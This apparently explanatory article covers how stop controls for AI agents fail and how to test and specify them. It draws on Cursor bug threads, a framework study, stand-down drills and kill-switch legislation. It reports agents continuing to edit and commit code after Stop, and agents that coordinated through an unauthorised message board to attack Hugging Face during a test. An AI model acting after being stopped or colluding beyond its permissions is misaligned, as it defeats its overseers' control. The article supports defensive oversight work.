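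A second user, on version 2.6.22, describes the thread's clearest case of an agent that appeared to have stopped but had not. After the user clicked Stop, text stopped appearing in the chat, but the agent kept editing code files and running commands. Nothing in the chat window showed that it was still working, and the user could end it only by closing Cursor.

It is unclear whether Cursor fixed the fault, and nobody in the thread confirms that it has gone. deanrie wrote that Cursor had changed some of Stop's behaviour starting with 2.6.22, the version the second user had. In May, when Hepworth was on 3.2.21, deanrie reported no progress on the original bug but said that a separate one, which made deleted chats reappear, had been fixed. A closing reply then said that recent updates "would have likely addressed this" and asked anyone still affected to open a new thread.

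The growth in tokens is good evidence that a model was still running, because Hepworth read it from Cursor's usage page and not from the chat itself. It doesn't show that the agent changed anything. The usage page also couldn't always be used as a check. When a deleted chat kept coming back in April, the page showed zero tokens for every chat.

*Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, the June report on version 3.7.19, describes an agent that kept changing files and committing code. The user also describes deleting a file, watching the agent recreate it, and seeing it return again after archiving the conversation. The person who replied for Cursor asked for a screen recording, since the logs don't capture what happens on the user's machine, and advised requiring approval for every action. The thread shows no fix. Both of the user's requests "completed normally" on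 Cursor's side, but that leaves several explanations open. The user may be mistaken, the stop may never have reached the server, or a command on the user's machine may have kept running after the request that started it ended.

### Finished work that still looks busy

Cursor users also report the opposite error. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, a user of versions 3.8.23 and 3.9.8 describes sub-agents that the display kept listing as "Working" after they had finished. Their records ended with the entry "success", and no process was running. Neither "Stop All" nor restarting Cursor had any effect. The reply says that Cursor's developers had run into the fault the week before and filed an internal bug report. The user had an AI agent diagnose the problem inside the affected conversation, so the explanation of the cause deserves less trust than the description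 of the symptom.

*Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing* reports much the same fault in version 3.12.17, from July 2026. The main agent had already used the results from three sub-agents, but about two hours later the panel still showed all three as starting up. The user points out that Cursor had marked earlier reports of this as fixed in 3.2.11. Another user, on 3.12.30, could clear a panel that read "10 Working" only by opening a new chat.

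A user can't always tell which of the two errors has occurred. In *Agent session won't terminate*, Jonathan Edwards, on version 3.8.11, had received a full answer from an agent running on Cursor's servers, but the sidebar still showed agents as active, one of them after two hours. Stop did nothing, and new messages waited in a queue behind the finished job. Edwards also believed that the agent was still using up a paid allowance. The reply says that the display never moved the chat to a finished state, and that an agent in this condition shouldn't be costing anything. It bases the claim about cost on its explanation of the fault rather than on Edwards's usage records. Its more useful advice is to check the agent's true state on a separate web page.

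According to the report *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a test command in version 2.3.1 of Google's Antigravity printed "49 passed in 10.45s", but Antigravity still showed it as running, and the cancel button had no effect. The status was wrong about the tests, which had finished, but processes named "log" were still running and used most of the computer's processing power until the user force-quit them. The user suspects that the fault is in the part of Antigravity that captures terminal output, because it appeared with three different models.

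Wrongly reporting that work is still running does less damage than wrongly reporting that it has stopped, but it still causes problems. The Antigravity user warns that the agent may start duplicate commands because the old ones still look active. Users also can't tell whether the Stop button has failed or the work had already ended.

Both errors can arise when the display keeps its own record of what is running and nobody compares that record with the workers. The user in the "Zombie" thread sensibly suggests that Cursor should check each entry at startup against the sub-agent's own record and the list of live processes.

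### Thirteen incidents without a rate

Khan searched more systematically, in the public issue trackers of the six frameworks in the study, and found 13 incidents from March 2025 onwards in which a stop, pause or resume control failed.

| Kind of failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Work done before a pause runs again when the agent resumes | 6 |
| Several approval pauses at once interfere with each other | 5 |
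| Work continues after a cancellation | 2 |

One of the two cancellation cases is from LangGraph, where a nested workflow didn't stop when it received the cancellation error. The other is from LlamaIndex, where a step ran to its end after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's own test of LlamaIndex had produced the same fault.

Khan counted conservatively, confirming only two incidents (the cancellation cases) among 130 candidates from a wider search of all six trackers and classing 24 as related. Many other posts about cancellation came from people asking how to stop a running agent at all.

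These reports don't show how often stops fail, because nobody knows how many times users pressed Stop without trouble. The 13 incidents also come from only three trackers, and most are from LangGraph's, the largest public tracker of the six. Khan calls the collection a lower bound on occurrence and claims no rate. The Cursor threads don't show a failure rate either, and most rely on one user's description.

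Stuck panels also may not be more common than work that silently continues after a false "stopped", even though people post about them more often. A panel that shows "Working" for two hours annoys people into writing a bug report, but users notice a false "stopped" only if they later find a changed file, a bill or an unexpected hotel room. Khan makes a similar point about approvals, where someone who rejects an action may never learn that it had already happened.

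### How to test a stop

A frequency has to be measured in a test, using a record kept outside the agent. The developer replaces the hotel and the mail server with stand-ins that record when each booking or email commits. The harness's own log is no substitute, because it would omit any work the harness has lost track of. In one demonstration, Khan had a tool send a real web request to a test server while a person was supposedly still deciding whether to approve it. The server logged the request 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection, so the rejection couldn't have prevented it.

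The times also have to be comparable. If the phone's clock is 0.3 s ahead of the server's, a booking made just after the phone shows "Stopped" can appear to have been made before it. The simplest solutions are to run everything on one machine or to have the display send a mark to the same log as the bookings when it changes to "Stopped".

Each trial then gives three measurements:

- **Effects between the stop and "Stopped".** Some of these are unavoidable, such as a booking that is 50 milliseconds from committing.
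- **Late effects**, which land after "Stopped". Each one proves that the display was wrong.
- **Time to quiescence**, from the stop until the last activity ends, according to the stand-ins and the list of processes.

In the hotel example with the truthful display, one effect occurs between the stop and "Stopped", there are no late effects, and the time to quiescence is 0.4 s. If the display instead changes at 6.0 s, the booking counts as a late effect, even though it happens at the same moment.

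Counting late effects isn't enough, because a harness could keep the count at zero by waiting an hour before it shows "Stopped", or by never showing it. Khan's definition of a working stop deliberately allows this, since it covers only what must not happen after the caller sees the stop, not how soon the caller sees it. CrewAI's timeout passed that part of Khan's test by reporting the timeout after the tool had finished. Measuring the time to quiescence, and the time from then until the display changes, exposes such a delay.

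A test has to keep observing the system after it reports "Stopped" for longer than the system's longest timer. If the harness retries failed requests after 60 seconds, a test that ends 10 seconds after "Stopped" can't detect the retry.

### When to press the button

A test that always stops the agent at the same moment provides little evidence about other moments. In the hotel example where the display changes on the click and the email is safely deleted, a late booking occurs only if the stop comes between 5.95 s and 6.25 s. If the stop comes earlier, the cancel message arrives in time, and if it comes later, the room is already booked and the display can show that.

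That interval is 0.3 s of a 40-second run, or 0.75%. If the tester presses Stop at random moments, the chance of missing the interval every time in n trials is 0.9925ⁿ, or 47% for 100 trials and 10% for 300. A targeted sweep of thirty stops, one every 50 milliseconds from 5.30 s to 6.75 s, puts five inside the interval. Real timings vary from run to run, so the test program should time each stop from an event, such as 100 milliseconds after the booking request leaves, rather than from the start of the run.

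Some faults don't depend on timing. Khan varied the length of an approval pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five lengths. The unwanted effect occurred during the pause in every run, so a few trials would have been enough to find this fault.

The test should also cover the situations in which stops are known to fail:

| Situation | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
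|---|---|---|
| Queued work | Stops the agent with steps waiting, and again while a step moves from the queue to the running list | A queued step takes effect after "Stopped" |
| Sub-agents | Stops the main agent while a sub-agent has a helper of its own | Either of them keeps working after "Stopped" |
| A stubborn tool | Uses a tool that ignores cancellation for 30 seconds | "Stopped" appears before the tool ends |
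| A lost reply | Cuts the connection after the booking request has left | The display claims to know the result |
| A lost stop | Cuts the connection before the stop request arrives | The display shows anything beyond "Stop requested" |
| A restart | Kills the harness after "Stopped" and starts it again | Old work resumes |
| Finished work | Lets everything finish without a stop | The display still shows it as running |

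The restart is worth testing on more than one computer. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph that appears when the program crashes while saving its progress. In one of its settings, LangGraph saves a finished step's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the step and its side effects, and another didn't. Several other developers saw the same repetition on different systems. A developer who tests the restart only on a laptop might therefore never see a fault that occurs on the company's server.

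The tester also needs a few runs with the stop control disconnected. The stand-ins should record a booking and an email in each of these runs. If they record nothing, the log is broken, and an empty log in the real trials is not evidence that the stop control worked.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the chance of a late effect in any one trial is *p*. The chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean series 5% of the time is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

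(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate of late effects |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The exact figure for 300 trials is 0.99%, so 300 trials without a fault support the claim "below 1%". Khan gives 1.3% for no faults in 300 trials, and below 0.4% for none in about 1,000. These figures are slightly higher because Khan uses Wilson's formula, which gives a two-sided interval. Khan also calculates that a fault that occurs in 3% of runs has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, of not appearing in 100 trials.

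A late-effect rate below 1% may still be too high. If a service handles 10,000 stops a day, 300 trials without a late effect can't rule out nearly 100 late effects a day. That might be tolerable for web searches, but for payments a developer would want thousands of trials, or a gate that makes late effects impossible.

A single late effect in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate of late effects to about 1.6%. The developer should then find the cause, repair it and start the count again with the new version. Repeating the series until one has no late effects doesn't show that the system is reliable, because even a faulty system will produce such a series given enough attempts.

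The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating one fixed script 300 times on one computer may amount to a single trial, since a program without randomness does the same thing each time. A targeted sweep is good for finding faults, but it doesn't measure how often users would meet them, because users don't aim for the worst 0.3 seconds. To estimate that rate, testers have to trigger stops at the moments when people really press the button, which a company can take from its own logs.

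Splitting the trials weakens the result too. If 300 trials cover six situations equally, each situation has 50, and the bound for each is 6%. A product that fails one restart in twenty would still pass all 50 restart trials about 8% of the time.

The same rule applies to stopping time. If all 300 trials reach quiescence within five seconds, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of stops take longer.

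### The stand-down drill

Repeated trials with stand-ins leave out the organisation that runs the agent, so they don't show whether the person on duty can find the control or whether the agent's passwords stop working. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an unsigned article published by Homeland Security Newswire in November 2026, proposed a "stand-down drill" to check both. The organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can't access any systems. According to the article, the organisation should give the agent no access until it is sure of this, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

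Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a similar exercise for internet providers in more practical detail. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes. Halfway through, with a notice to a supplier pending and an account update queued, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks, independently of the agent's own display, whether the queued actions stopped, the passwords became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. "A green dashboard indicator is insufficient evidence," Tsipursky writes. Eurasia Review also calls for independent confirmation, and adds that staff must be able to keep essential work going without the AI. This matters because an operator who can't do without the agent will hesitate to stop it.

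The Homeland Security Newswire article's most distinctive demand is that organisations run the drill on agents working as a team. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a security test. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The article concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they are able to do together.

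The incident supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show agents carrying on after an order to stop. A better argument for group drills comes from how groups work. Suppose a user stops an agent that is about to book a hotel, but the agent has already posted "hotel still to book" on a shared list. Another agent reads the list and makes the booking. The stopped agent passes every check, even though the booking went ahead. The shared list is in effect a queue that belongs to no single agent, so a drill that tests each agent separately won't find it.

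In a group drill, testers should stop one agent and check whether the others take over its work. They should then stop all the agents and monitor the shared lists, mailboxes and files as well as the agents themselves. The drill should also include a restart, because a message left on a shared list will still be there when the agents come back.

A drill also shows how long people take to respond. Eurasia Review describes a case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data transfers during a security evaluation, and within an hour it ended the runs and isolated the machines. That may be a good time for an unexpected event, but it is very long compared with the fraction of a second a booking takes to commit. People probably spent most of the hour working out what was happening, and a test of the software alone would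 not have measured that delay.

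## What should the specification of a stop control contain?

If a stopped agent's job passes to another agent through a shared list, whether the stop failed depends on what the control was supposed to cover. Most products don't specify this in writing. Khan writes that the six frameworks broke guarantees implied by the controls' names and documentation but not promised in a formal specification, and leaves it to each framework's developers to say which gaps are bugs. A written specification would settle in advance which gaps are bugs. Existing standards and laws already contain parts of such a specification.

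### The emergency stop in a factory

An emergency stop button on a production line may halt one machine or the whole line, and a worker in an emergency has no time to find out which. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these buttons (ISO 13850), uses the term "span of control" for the section of machinery that a button halts. By default, the span must cover the whole machine. A designer may divide it if stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but must then define each span clearly and make it identifiable.

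One human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the person must not have to weigh the consequences first. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and until then no start command works on the stopped operations. Resetting the button must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it by pressing Start.

An agent needs the same rule. The harness should not send a waiting email just because the user lifted the stop.

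ISO 13850 requires a machine's designer to define which parts must halt, rather than listing them for every machine. It applies to machinery, so it places no duty on the maker of a phone assistant. The laws and bills on AI don't require the designer to define what must halt.

### What the EU and US texts say

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "interrupt the system through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The article defines neither "halt" nor "safe state". For an agent moving $500 between two banks, the provider would have to work out whether the button covers a payment that has already left the first bank, and whether having the money in neither account counts as a safe state.

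This requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an explainer on the amendment, describes how the high-risk requirements for most industrial machines will move into the EU's machinery regulation. A hotel assistant fits none of the fields that Cuatrecasas names, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover it.

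The United States has two bills but no law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists it as in committee. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described action as unlikely in the near term because the House was about to break until after the midterm elections.

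The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running the model), terminate user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These details come from a draft on Lieu's website, dated ten days before the bill was introduced.

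The draft doesn't define "shut down" or mention queued work or tool calls in progress. Even "stop inference" is ambiguous. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* paraphrases it as stopping a model from processing new requests, which might allow answers already under way to finish. In the hotel example, the model's developer could stop all inference at 6.0 s and the user would still get a room and a sent email, because the model had already requested both and the harness would carry out the requests. Marlin, a critic of the bill quoted in Computer Weekly, argues that the switch "has to reach what the agent can do and touch". A definition might come later, since the draft directs the Department of Homeland Security to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days of enactment.

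The draft's requirements for proof are much stronger. A company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model and its operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this through an audit, inspection or similar check. Violating the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The Senate bill is Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to fast-track it, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy said that any advanced AI model sold in the country would need a kill switch, and that the companies, not the government, would operate it. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* quotes him calling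 such a switch "basically an emergency shut-off". Neither description covers what must shut off besides the model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, which is a fair question because the mandate's scope is unclear.

| Rule | Status in early October 2026 | What must halt |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Published in 2015 for machinery; under periodic review | The span of control, which the designer must define |
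| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | "The system", with no further definition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, in committee | Inference, user access and the technology itself; "shut down" has no definition |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate bill; Paul blocked the fast track | An advanced AI model, in Kennedy's description |

A developer could therefore comply with any of the three AI texts and still have to decide what happens to the email.

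### An entry for one control

A specification needs one entry for each stop control. This is an entry for the hotel assistant's middle control, with an illustrative time limit:

```
Name            Stop this task
Covers          everything the assistant started for this trip
Excludes        other jobs, status queries, the log, messages to the user
Who may use it  the user who gave the task; the account's administrator
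Order           block new side effects; cancel calls already sent;
                end the workers; report
Deadlines       one for each layer, and 5 s for the whole stop
Unknown result  query the service; never resend; tell the user
No answer       kill the process, withdraw its permissions,
                refuse its late output
Status          stop requested, stopping, stopped,
                or stopped with an outcome unknown
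Record          what was completed, prevented and left uncertain
Resuming        only on a new instruction, after a fresh check
```

### Scopes and the people who may use them

The control's name should identify what it stops. "Stop this task" is more informative than "Stop", and the same name should appear on the button, in the help page and in the API. The API should require callers to state a scope, so that nobody gets one by accident. If a later version changes what the name covers, as happened with Ctrl+C in Codex, the developer should treat that as a product change and tell users.

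A rule defines what the stop control must halt better than a list of tools does. A list is out of date as soon as a developer adds a tool, but a rule such as "everything the assistant started for this trip" covers the new tool automatically, as long as the harness records which task each piece of work belongs to.

Specifying what must continue after a stop is just as important. Under ISO's standard, an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The closest equivalents in an agent are the log, the messages to the user and the status query that checks whether a hotel room has been booked. If "stop everything" also halted the status query, the user might learn about the booking only from the hotel.

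When factory designers assign spans of control, they also consider which parts of a machine a person can see. An agent has no visible parts, so the display has to show what the control would stop. For example, it could list "hotel booking, email to your team, train search" next to "Stop this task".

The texts differ on who may use the stop control. Article 14 gives the power to the people assigned to oversight, who might not include the person using the system, while both US bills give it to the AI company. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks who should hold it for AI inside business software, where it could be the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Both will usually need a control, with different scopes. The customer should be able to stop its own agents without waiting for the vendor, and the vendor may have to stop a faulty model for all customers.

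Stopping should also be easier than resuming. If the user's partner picks up the phone and says "stop", the harness should hold the email, but only the user should be able to release it. Stops with the widest scope shouldn't be this easy to trigger, because a false one does real damage. Marlin warns that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract people who want to steal it, fake an order or demand a ransom. The system should therefore require stronger evidence of who is asking when a stop affects more people. Khan's gate leaves it to the operator to check that a recorded approval came from the right person.

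### The order of actions and the deadlines

The harness should block new side effects first because this is the only step that takes effect immediately, needs no cooperation from anything else and is easy to reverse. If the harness first waited 1.5 s for the model to finish its current step, it would reach the queue at 7.5 s, half a second after the email had gone out.

The stop control should next try to cancel the calls already sent, because they may commit within a fraction of a second. It can stop the train search later. The device can silence its own speaker at the same time.

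The specification should set a separate deadline for each part of the stop, because a single deadline would miss most of what the user cares about. The speaker can go quiet in a fifth of a second, but a background process may need several seconds to close its files. If one five-second limit covered everything, an assistant could keep talking for four seconds after "stop" and still meet its specification.

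The specification should also measure each deadline from the moment the harness receives the stop request, because no developer can promise how soon a request will reach a distant server. It should separately require the display to show "Stop requested" until the harness receives the request.

### Unknown results and workers that don't answer

For a call with no known result, the harness should send status queries and never repeat the call. The specification must also set how long the queries continue and who must find out the result if they fail. For a hotel booking, the harness might check after 1, 5 and 30 seconds, then every ten minutes for a day. On a private phone, the user then takes over and should get the hotel's telephone number and the booking key. In a company, a named member of staff should take over, because otherwise each person who sees "outcome unknown" can assume that someone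 else is dealing with it.

A worker that doesn't respond may still be able to act. The harness can send it a request to end, kill its process at the deadline, withdraw its permissions and reject any output that arrives later. Only the first step requires the worker to respond, but killing the process requires access to the machine it runs on, which the harness may have lost.

Permissions that expire automatically cover that case. In IT Brew's article, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If a credential lasts 15 minutes and only the harness can renew it, a lost worker can make new bookings for at most 15 minutes. A shorter lifetime reduces the damage, but then even a brief fault in the renewal service stops every agent.

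Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, suggests giving each agent workload its own identity so that the operator can revoke one workload's access without affecting the others.

### What the user gets afterwards

The specification should list the display states from the previous section, with the evidence that each one needs. A status disappears from the screen, so the system also needs a record that lasts. For the hotel example it might read:

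```
Completed   Hotel room, booked at 6.25 s. Cancelling costs $80.
Prevented   Email to the team, deleted from the queue at 6.0 s.
Uncertain   Nothing.
```

The "prevented" line is easy to leave out because nothing happened, but the user may want to write to the team, who are still waiting to hear about the hotel. The "uncertain" line keeps the user from making a second booking while the first is unresolved. The harness should store this record outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it.

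The specification should set conditions for resuming, because the agent's plan may be out of date by then. Releasing the stop should allow the agent to act again without restarting anything, just as resetting a factory machine's emergency stop button does not restart the machine. When the user gives a new instruction, the agent should check each remaining step against that instruction and the current situation before acting. For example, a price may have changed, or the user may have already sent an email that the agent had queued.

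The agent also has to avoid repeating what it finished before the stop. Khan states this as a separate guarantee, that each intended effect happens at most once even if the run pauses and resumes. In Khan's tests, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph repeated effects from before an approval pause, whereas three other frameworks kept the completed work. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, but users are unlikely to have read it and may not expect that resuming a trip booking could reserve a second room.

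A stop must also survive a crash. The harness should save the stop to disk with the unfinished trip, so that it finds both if it restarts overnight.

### A complete specification for the hotel assistant

This version has three scopes. To show the difference between the second and the third, suppose the assistant also runs a background price alert that the user set up last week for a different trip. All the deadlines are illustrative and run from the moment the assistant recognises the command. The stand-ins in the last column are test services that replace the real hotel, mail server and train site.

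| Layer | "Be quiet" | "Stop this task" | "Stop everything" | Deadline (illustrative) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Silence the speaker and discard unheard speech | The same | The same | 0.2 s | A recording of the speaker |
| Display | Keep showing the answer and the work in progress | Show the status of the stop and the trip's open work | Show the status and the open work of every job | 0.1 s for "Stop requested" | A screen recording, timed by the same clock as the stand-ins |
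| Model generation | Continue as text | Refuse further output for the trip and abort the request | Refuse all output and abort every request | 0.1 s to refuse output; 5 s to end the computation | The model server's list of open requests |
| Queue | Leave the email in place | Delete the email; return messages the user typed ahead | Do the same for every job | 0.05 s | The mail stand-in receives nothing |
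| Booking call | Let it continue | Send a cancel, then find out the result | Do the same for every call already sent | 0.05 s to send the cancel; 5 s for a result or "outcome unknown" | The booking stand-in's record agrees with the display |
| Sub-agent | Continue the train search | End the search and any helpers it started | End all of the user's sub-agents | 1 s to end by itself; killed at 2 s | No process left, and no further requests at the train stand-in |
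| Background processes | Continue | End those that serve the trip; keep the price alert | End all of the user's processes, including the price alert | 3 s to close files, then killed | The operating system's list of processes |

Suppose the user says "stop this task" at 6.0 s. The harness has to delete the email and send the cancel request by 6.05 s. The speaker goes quiet at 6.2 s and the search ends at 6.4 s, both within their limits, but the booking commits at 6.25 s. The assistant has still met its specification, because the table requires it to send a cancel request and report the result truthfully, but not to prevent the booking.

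A bare "stop" has no column because it doesn't identify a scope. As in the earlier rule, the specification should require the harness to hold new side effects first and then find out which scope the user meant.

A developer should replace the deadlines with limits based on measurements of the real product, taken over both good and poor connections. If the product misses a limit in one stop out of ten, its operators learn to ignore the alarm.

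### Objections

Most users will not learn three scopes. Summer Yue typed four different messages in three minutes, and a table of scopes would not have helped her. The design has to work for someone who knows only the word "stop", so a bare "stop" must always do the same thing. Once the harness has put the work on hold, the screen can offer the scopes as choices, such as "Carry on quietly", "Stop the trip" and "Stop everything".

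Some products also need fewer scopes. If an assistant never runs more than one job, "stop this task" and "stop everything" do the same thing, and a second button only adds confusion. The default for factory machines, one span of control covering the whole machine, is a good starting point, and developers should depart from it only for a reason. Some users will still press the wrong button or put the phone away without choosing, and their email will wait, perhaps too long. The specification can't prevent that, but it can require the product to show the waiting email.

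**Confirmation slows an urgent stop.** If a call takes 5 s to commit and a cancel takes 0.3 s to arrive, the earlier formula gives a 94% chance of preventing the call. A confirmation dialog that takes the user 2 s to answer lowers that chance to 54%. The entry for each control should therefore forbid questions such as "Are you sure?" before the hold begins. Any questions should come during the hold, before a cancellation that costs $80 or before work resumes.

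Confirmation from the workers is a different matter. Waiting for it delays the word "Stopped" on the display but doesn't delay the stop.

Accidental presses do happen, and factories guard against them without asking the operator to confirm. ISO 13850 describes a protective shroud that makes the button harder to press by mistake. On a phone, the developer can keep the button away from Send or require a half-second press. Requiring that press would lower the chance in the same example to 84%, unless the harness starts the hold at first touch and releases it if the user lets go early.

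The objection is stronger for a system that many people depend on. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services, and the House draft directs the department to consider this risk and whether to require a way to switch to a backup system or an earlier version. If a hospital's scheduling runs on the agent, an immediate hold is itself harmful. It may be reasonable there to require a second person's approval for a complete shutdown, while letting any operator stop a single agent at once. If the hospital has no backup, though, a better-written stop control won't prevent the harm from a shutdown.

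**The specification cannot make outside services comply**, and it has to include this limit. It binds the harness but cannot oblige a hotel's booking service to read a cancel message. Laws have a similar limit. An order under the House bill would go to the AI company, and Marlin points out that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no US order reaches.

The developer can still choose which services the agent uses, and on what terms. For each outside tool, the specification should record whether the service accepts cancel requests, whether it answers status queries, and what it costs to reverse an action. A large customer can require the first two in its contract. If a service offers neither and its actions are expensive to reverse, the agent shouldn't be able to call it without further protection, such as user approval. Under ISO 13850, a machine's emergency stop likewise may not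 replace other safeguards.

The short delay before sending doesn't need the hotel's help either. With a five-second delay, the booking request would still have been in the queue when the user said "stop". But every booking would take five seconds longer, and occasionally someone else would book the last room during the delay.
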